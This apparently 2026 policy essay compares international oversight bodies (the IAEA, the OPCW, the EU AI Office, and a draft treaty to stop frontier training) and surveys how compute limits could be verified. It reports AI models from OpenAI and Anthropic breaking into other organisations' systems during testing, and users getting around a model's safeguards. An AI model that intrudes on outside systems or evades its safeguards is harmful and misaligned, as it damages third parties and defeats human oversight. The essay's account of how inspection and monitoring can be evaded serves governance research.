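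On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool, an export-control directive that made Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. According to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw, the directive followed a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to help find software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic disputed. Anthropic added safeguards and worked with federal agencies, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners.

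The suspension had an effect faster than any voluntary pledge has. If the safeguards were weak, users everywhere were safer for the 18 days it lasted. But no independent body was responsible for deciding whether the report was right or whether the new safeguards were good enough. In their July criticism of the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues wrote that officials imposed and reversed the suspension at their own discretion, without a statutory process. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the review was meant to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". A German hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model, with no right of appeal, because of a decision whose stated purpose was to help the United States.

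| Question | UN scientific panel | IPCC | OpenAI's US-led forum | US Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Governments elect the leaders, who choose the authors | Not stated | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who pays? | Three governments and a private fund | Mostly governments, voluntarily | Not stated | Congress |
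| Who supplies information? | Researchers and companies | Researchers | Not stated | Companies, other agencies and outside reports |
| Who can block? | No government, though members seek consensus | Any government, for the summary | Not stated | The president or a court |
| Own technical staff? | No; borrowed UN staff and experts with other jobs | Very few; mostly volunteer authors | Independent experts would take part | Yes, including CAISI |

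### Capture by the industry that holds the expertise

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. An agency can be captured without bribes, for example by hiring most of its staff from a few companies, depending on those companies for data and gradually adopting their view of which risks are serious.

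Independence is especially hard to secure in AI oversight because so few people outside the developers understand frontier models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess these models, and called the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". Governments are also major customers of AI companies. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 proposed a national security reserve of AI specialists from the private sector, and ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An overseer under such a government might be lenient with a company that supplies its army, or harsh with one that refuses.

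Even a well-established regulator with legal powers can come to depend on a company it regulates for technical judgement. This happened in aviation, which Altman cites as a model and Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of Boeing's own aircraft, because they knew the designs best and the agency lacked the staff. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed this delegation among other failures. Congress then gave the agency more say over which Boeing employees could do the work.

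The simplest way to protect an oversight body's independence is to exclude people with ties to the industry. The EU bars the 60 experts on the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and the EU's AI Office must actively manage conflicts of interest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission publishes the experts' declarations of interest. This panel is better protected from companies than the UN's, but the Commission chooses its members, so it would not look neutral to the US or Chinese government. A ban on industry ties also excludes many of the people who know most about how developers train and test their latest models.

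As a compromise, an engineer from a developer could work at the oversight body on a two-year secondment and then return. The engineer would bring current knowledge but might hesitate to embarrass a future boss, and rival companies would worry about their secrets. A cooling-off period, during which former officials may not join a company they oversaw, would reduce that hesitation. But good engineers might refuse the job because the field changes so fast. At the recent rate, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete would double three to six times during a two-year absence. A narrower rule could bar staff from examining a former employer's models while letting them work on everyone else's.

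An oversight body's funding also needs protection from the companies it oversees. Suppose those companies earn a combined $200 billion a year and the body needs $200 million. If it relied on donations and one company gave $80 million, that company could threaten to withdraw 40% of the budget over a single report. A compulsory levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise the same $200 million, and no company could reduce its payment because it disliked a finding. The largest developer would still pay the most, so the law should give it no control over the rate and send the money through a common fund.

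An international body could instead collect dues from governments by a formula. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, where members' contributions depend on national income and are reviewed every three years. But governments can refuse to pay what they owe. At the briefing on the AI panel's report, Guterres explained that the UN had long had to return unspent money it had never received because members had not paid their dues. A reserve covering a year or two of spending would give an AI body some time to resist a large member that stopped paying.

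Guaranteed access may be the most important remedy, because independent appointments and funding help little if the developer decides what the body can see. CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, and OpenAI could legally block some of METR's conclusions. A body with a legal right of access to models, training records and staff could repeat a developer's tests and run its own. It would also need computing power that developers do not control. Google and Microsoft sell much of the world's cloud capacity, so a body without its own machines might have to rent from a company it was examining.

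## What real power means for an international body

Governments have given international bodies many powers besides a right of access. This table lists seven, roughly in order of how far each intrudes on a country or company.

| Power | Consent it needs | A body that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish findings | None from those it writes about | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Demand information | A law or treaty agreed beforehand | The European Commission, from AI developers |
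| Inspect declared sites | The state's, when it joins | The IAEA |
| Inspect undeclared sites | The state's when it joins, and in practice its cooperation on the day | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| License an activity | The state's, when it joins | The International Seabed Authority, for deep-sea mining |
| Order a halt | None beyond UN membership, but any of five powers can veto the order | The UN Security Council |
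| Penalise | A law or treaty agreed beforehand | The European Commission, through fines |

A body can have a strong power without the weaker ones. The European Commission can fine an American AI company, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in 2006, but relied on the IAEA to find out whether it had.

A government that accepted inspections when it joined the body can still refuse a particular visit, because inspectors need visas, escorts and somebody to let them in. The body's power then depends on the consequences of refusing.

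An international body may have strong powers that its members never use. The OPCW can launch a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site within 12 hours of notifying the country (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of its executive council, so a suspected country would need many allies. But no member has ever requested one. A request might provoke a counter-request, and an inspection that missed a violation would make the violator look innocent. The US Congress also allowed the president to refuse such an inspection on national security grounds.

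Licensing fails if an important country stays outside. The United States never joined the treaty that gives the seabed authority its powers, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for deep-sea mining under American law.

### The Baruch Plan and the weaker agency that followed

The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for nuclear control presented to the UN in 1946, would have created an international authority with nearly all these powers. The authority would have owned or managed every activity that could lead directly to a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and would have licensed and inspected other nuclear activities.

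The plan's reliance on ownership came from an earlier report by American officials and scientists. They doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear plants, because a plant that made reactor fuel could also make material for bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Some AI proposals use the same logic. Wasil describes Ian Hogarth's "Island" model, which would confine superintelligence research to one secure international facility.

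Bernard Baruch added swift punishment for violators and said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto, objected to foreign control of its industry and proposed that countries destroy their bombs before agreeing on inspections. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

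The plan's strength may not have been the only reason it failed. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might have rejected a milder plan too.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, required much less of countries. They kept their own nuclear programmes, and the agency both promoted civilian nuclear energy and checked for military use. At first it could inspect only material and equipment that countries obtained through it or chose to place under its supervision. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, and after a failure in Iraq the agency gained wider access. It took the agency four decades to get from a limited mandate to its present powers, which still fall far short of those Baruch proposed.

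### What IAEA inspectors can do

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the agency's accounting and inspection measures. The country declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then compare its records with what they find, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. They aim to notice the loss of enough material for one bomb in time for other countries to respond. For plutonium, the agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms.

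If the declarations leave important questions open, the agency can request a special inspection, which may cover undeclared places. It has made such a request against a government's wishes only once, in North Korea.

The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, makes wider access more routine. A country that accepts it must also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can take samples elsewhere to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but the NPT doesn't require countries to accept it.

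When the International Atomic Energy Agency can't resolve a problem, its director general reports to its 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find a country in breach by majority vote, with no vetoes, and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Sanctions there need nine of 15 votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with limited means. It has roughly 300 inspectors, and safeguards receive more than a third of its regular budget of a little over €400 million a year.

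### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s. Inspectors visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings.

The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then required Iraq to accept inspections almost anywhere. Iraqi soldiers still fired warning shots when one team tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment, but inspectors dismantled the programme over the following years. Inspectors have rarely had such broad powers, and they got them here because Iraq had lost a war and was under severe sanctions.

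In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples taken by IAEA inspectors indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to contain undeclared nuclear waste. When the IAEA requested a special inspection of the sites in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

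The Board referred the case to the Security Council in April. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, which China opposed and could have vetoed. The United States then negotiated a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production until 2002. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, 13 years after it refused the inspection.

Iran's case has lasted even longer. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites, and the agency's investigation led the Board to find Iran in breach in 2005. Russia and China did not use their vetoes, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. In a 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted much more inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits and stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

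On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined. IAEA (2025) records that the agency stopped all field inspections in Iran for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. NDTV reported that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium by the agency's last estimate, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. By November the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the declared material at the affected facilities, according to PBS.

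The inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again in a second war that began in February 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

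In October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At a Board meeting in November, the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

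Iran has an obvious motive to hide what remains of its nuclear programme. But a country under attack may also fear that its enemies will use inspectors' reports to choose targets. An AI inspectorate would face a similar problem, because an attacker could use a register of large data centres in the same way.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the veto. If one of the deal's members complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back, but it couldn't veto their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China consider them invalid. The mechanism did not restore inspections. Russia and China had also accepted it only for use against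 Iran, not against themselves.

### The countries that can choose what inspectors see

The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and none of them has to accept comprehensive safeguards. Each has instead made a voluntary offer listing civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency chooses a few from the list. These offers partly answered complaints from countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would burden only their industries, and were never meant to check the five countries' weapons programmes.

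The most serious difficulty with using the IAEA as a model for AI is that the United States and China would be the main countries under inspection, and in the nuclear system both choose what inspectors can see. Copying that system exactly would give inspectors full access to countries with few advanced chips, while letting Washington and Beijing decide which of their own data centres to open. Each could also veto any Security Council action against itself.

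Great powers have accepted stricter inspections elsewhere. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's nuclear forces. OPCW inspectors checked the destruction of Russia's and the United States' declared chemical weapons, which Russia completed in 2017 and the United States in 2023. In both cases, though, the inspections covered reductions in weapons that the countries had already decided they could do without. Under an AI treaty, they might have to restrain a technology that both still consider essential.

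### What the European Commission can do to an AI company

The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds the strongest power over frontier AI of any international body. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

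The Commission can first ask a developer for documents and information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can request access to the source code and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

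The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request under Article 93. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the same limit applies to breaking the rules or withholding information or access. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must hear the company before it decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

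The US government doesn't have to agree to the EU's AI rules. American companies accept them because they want to sell in Europe, and a company that found them too costly could leave the European market. Chinese developers have the same choice. The European Commission therefore has real power over models on the European market but much less, and perhaps none, over a model that a company uses only in California.

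The EU's AI Office also has few people. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff, and that the office had struggled to get access to some of those models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "from a corporate blog".

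### The first European cases and the research exemptions

That break-in and a similar incident at Anthropic, whose models got into three organisations' systems during testing, have become the first test of these powers. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was assessing the replies as of 6 December 2026. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

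The investigations may fail because of two exemptions in the EU's AI Act. Article 2(6) exempts models that developers create and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

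Months before the incidents, Pistillo (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, concluded in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act arguably covers a model that staff use internally, unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. The Act arguably does not cover testing before any internal use. But the developer of a model that the Act does cover must reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development before release.

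The answer may therefore depend on whether each model was already on the European market when the test took place. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the market, the exemption for work before release would be harder to apply to it than to an unreleased model. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission's powers will have a gap much like the one the IAEA faced in Iraq. It will be able to examine a model a company has put on sale, but not the experiments on the next one, even if those experiments damage other people's systems. EU legislators could narrow the exemptions, though researchers would probably object that this would burden ordinary work too.

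Speed is another limitation. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so at least four months will have passed before a formal investigation opens, and any fine would come later. Part of the delay comes from procedures that protect companies from arbitrary decisions. The US Commerce Department suspended two Anthropic models in June without such procedures.

### A draft treaty that would stop frontier training

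The most demanding detailed proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. In November 2025 its researchers published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

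| Compute used for a training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance reporting, monitoring and approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that amount. The draft also bans further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP, because many are already freely available and governments can't recall them.

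To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small undeclared group could do only limited harm. Countries would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

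As training methods improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years and could be trained without approval. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect violations. This restriction may be the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because research is easier to hide than a data centre.

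The treaty would have a technical body that could order a pause in a training run if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour. In an emergency, its director could also tighten the compute limits immediately for up to 30 days. But the body wouldn't be independent of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would appoint the director and could recall them or veto the technical body's decisions. A training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

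This gives each power an unusually strong check on the other. China's inspector could stop a medium-sized training run in California, and an American inspector could stop one in Beijing. However, the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so as that article is written, either country could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which, under the draft, both are expected to use anyway.

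Enforcement would begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, countries could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. According to the draft, chips would be easier to disable if they were kept in a few known facilities. The two powers could probably make such threats credible against a small country. If one of them broke the treaty, the other could not appeal to a higher authority and would have to threaten a nuclear-armed rival or restart its own programme.

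The researchers acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspectors will leak secrets. They hope that governments will start with transparency measures and work up to the full treaty. The draft is useful even to people who reject its aim, because it shows how much control a government would have to give up to make a ban on frontier training enforceable.

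### Is the IAEA still worth copying?

Akash Wasil's main criticism of an "IAEA for AI" is that the IAEA can find a violation but can't punish it. Enforcement depends on powerful countries, whose policies change, as when the United States left the 2015 deal with Iran after an election. Wasil finds the same weakness in the OPCW. Its members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 over chemical weapons, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. The OPCW opened no official investigation after the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

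Wasil adds that countries created the IAEA after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, when nobody doubted the danger, whereas experts still disagree about the worst risks from AI. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, warns that comparisons with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed, since governments now often prefer to adapt existing institutions or sign nonbinding agreements.

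Defenders of the IAEA can answer that inspectors are more credible when they don't also decide on punishment. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later confirmed the agency's finding. The inspectors couldn't prevent the war, but they gave governments accurate information that contradicted the most powerful member's case.

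The slow spread of nuclear weapons also supports the agency's defenders. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Some of this restraint is due to American alliances and pressure rather than the agency. Wasil accepts that inspections provide valuable information, and suggests that even a temporary AI agreement could succeed by buying time for safety research.

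How much failure the world can tolerate depends on the danger. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and most people still consider the treaty worthwhile. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence built outside an agreement could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, in which case an agency with the IAEA's record would not be good enough. An agency that prevented most violations could still do a lot of good if the danger were AI-assisted cyberattacks or serious accidents.

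The IAEA's weak enforcement also matters less when other countries have time to act on its warnings. After North Korea refused an IAEA inspection in 1993, they had 13 years to prevent its first nuclear test and still failed. A developer that shut inspectors out of a large data centre might need only months to train a much more capable model.

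## What inspectors could verify

Both designs depend on verification. Under pledge and review, foreign experts can embarrass a government over a false report only if they discover that it is false, and Norland's reviewers couldn't tell whether the reported count of nine models was right. A powerful oversight body needs grounds to act. The IAEA's board could refer North Korea to the Security Council because inspectors' samples contradicted the country's declaration. Without such evidence, an AI inspectorate would have to act on accusations or do nothing.

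Rules in the EU, the United States and China require AI developers to report on their own systems. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, warns that such reports don't replace outside checks.

### Which promises outsiders could check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that a promise has to be turned into a specific claim before anyone can check it. For example, "We will develop AI safely" is too vague and would have to be replaced by a claim that is either true or false, such as "None of our 12 registered data centres trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP between January and June." Proposals often use compute limits because they can be stated this precisely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats these limits as a stand-in for safety, because researchers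 don't yet understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly.

| Promise | What outsiders could examine | What they could miss | How well they could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the number and location of chips | Factory and sales records, buildings, power use | Smuggled chips and small sites | Well, for large sites |
| Carry out no undeclared large training run | Logs, power and network traffic at known sites | Runs at unknown sites, or spread over several | Fairly well at known sites, poorly elsewhere |
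| Test models before release | Test reports, dates and the model itself | Models that a company uses only internally | Well for whether a test took place, poorly for what it proves |
| Protect model weights | Security arrangements and mock attacks | A copy that somebody has already taken | Only the precautions |
| Stop certain kinds of research | Staff, code and experiments | Small teams with few chips | Poorly |

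Inspectors would start with chips because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Model weights are much harder to account for, since a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and that ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove that it had done so.

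### Declarations and supply-chain records

Inspectors would start by comparing each country's list of chips with the records of the companies that made, sold and bought them. *How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips obey the rules, sending every new chip to a monitored site, and finding existing chips that are outside monitored sites. The eight proposals it compared concentrate on the first task, but the paper predicts that the search for existing chips will fail first.

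New chips are fairly easy to track. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need, and nobody could currently build a factory for such chips in secret. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

Existing chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an Nvidia H100, they could fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the buildings that house 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Smuggled chips are especially likely to be missing from a register because they often leave no formal records.

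The IAEA also starts from declarations. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the agency uses to assess countries' nuclear programmes and looked for an equivalent of each for AI models and compute. Krawec assessed how technically complex each tool would be, whether it needed cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it and whether it could start within a year. The paper discusses three in detail:

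- A public database of news, company announcements, research papers and shipping data is highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's internal version collects new items twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining it.
- Voluntary reports by developers are moderately feasible. Companies already publish documents about their models' risks, but they choose what to include.
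- A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre has low feasibility, because no international body has the power to demand one.

These ratings show how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. A database of public information is easy to build but would seldom expose a careful cheat, while an inventory gives inspectors something definite to check. The IAEA gets more out of weak sources by comparing them. If a company declares 50,000 chips but buys enough electricity for 80,000 and advertises for staff at an unlisted site, inspectors have a good reason to visit.

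### Inspecting data centres

An inspector can count chips, check their serial numbers against the register, and install seals and cameras, all with existing technology. Finding out what the chips have been used for takes more work.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner's logs account for only 6 million, the missing 1.2 million would be enough for a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban. The owner might say that some chips were idle or broken. Inspectors could check this against power records, and rerun a sample of the logged work to see whether it gives the recorded result. But to rerun it, they would need the developer's code and data, or a machine that both sides trusted to hold them.

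If inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, its owner can switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. *How to Catch a GPU* considers monitoring known sites technically solvable, largely because of this option. But switching a cluster off is expensive, since the same chips may also serve paying customers. The paper leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Inspecting known sites reveals nothing about undeclared ones, and a government may refuse to open a military data centre even if nothing there breaks the rules.

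### Satellites and electricity records

Governments can already use satellites to look for undeclared sites without the suspected country's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls such tools "national technical means", a term from arms control. Treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from interfering with each other's national technical means.

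Cooling equipment is a data centre's most recognisable feature from above. The first three columns of the table below are based on *How to Catch a GPU*. The training times assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 3 days | 10 months |
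| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 80 years |

The paper concludes that outsiders can mostly detect sites with at least 10,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of other chips, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. This figure comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer (2025), who tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be better at finding them. However, the figure is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, the paper can't rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected.

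Electricity records have similar limits and usually require a utility's cooperation. A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but it could belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or one of at least several hundred ordinary data centres of that size. Inspectors can use the records to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a building contains AI chips.

A strict compute cap is much harder to verify than a loose one. Governments could police a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP by concentrating on large sites, but a cap of 10²⁴ would require them to find, within a month, installations that look like hospitals.

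### Monitoring built into hardware

Computer systems could also record how people use them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 mechanisms for doing this. Cloud companies' billing records are available now and show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against owners who try to disguise what their chips are doing.

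A meter on each chip would provide stronger evidence. Such meters are among the mechanisms a treaty would need most, but they are also among the least mature. In one design, a separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors all data entering and leaving the AI chip and counts the chip's calculations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia's engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. The paper cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a proper system, and that the system would take another four years to spread widely. If the companies started in January 2027, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

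The paper recommends holding the meters to the IAEA's standard, under which interference must leave a trace, so they wouldn't have to be impossible to break. A seal on a container, for example, shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, though it doesn't stop anyone from doing so.

Monitoring can also work from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes observing a whole cluster's connection to the outside world, which does not require a processor that both sides trust. The method produces raw evidence of compute use, so inspectors would still have to work out whether the activity broke a rule.

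### Interviews, whistleblowers and limits on research

Limits on research are the hardest promises to verify because a small team can accomplish a lot with few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

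The paper catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, or at least make violations less likely. They cover secret projects, declared AI companies, known chips and the spread of dangerous knowledge. Scher ranked them informally by cost and benefit, without testing them. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work ranked highest against secret projects, and governments could use both immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in penalties and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A person who exposed a secret government AI project might face prison, so Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels and asylum for the whistleblower's family.

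Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical sites. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, a large but manageable number. A good tip can lead inspectors to a building that satellites would miss. But if nobody comes forward, inspectors can't tell whether there is no secret project or its staff are keeping quiet out of loyalty or fear.

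A secret team might be easier to catch once it tried to use its results. It might develop a new training method on a few hidden chips and then need a large, monitored cluster to train a frontier model with it. Inspectors who reviewed the code for that run might notice the unfamiliar method. AI software could do most of the review and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then have to verify that the software was reliable and that the company had shown it all the code.

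Interviews and whistleblowers will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people who might talk. It would still need chips, so even the limits on research would come to depend on finding hidden data centres. Scher remains uncertain whether countries could verify those limits.

### How long these methods will work

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI even if they wanted to. They fall into four groups: failures to track and monitor hardware, the erosion of compute thresholds, the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models, and political obstacles. The paper rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse, and four as reversible.

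Better training methods reduce the compute needed to train a given model. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold reduction each year, which is the lowest of Barnett's estimates; the highest is sixtyfold. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in about two years at the slow rate, and in about seven months at the fast one. Satellites would have little chance of finding a site with only 1,000 chips.

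Inspectors could verify whether anyone is training a catastrophically dangerous model. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it would take only a few. Nobody can prove that every copy of a model has been deleted, so inspectors have a much better chance of preventing the training than of controlling the model afterwards.

A government that refuses inspections could change its mind after an accident, but by then the chips might have spread too widely for inspectors to find them. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now, keep the supply chain concentrated and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

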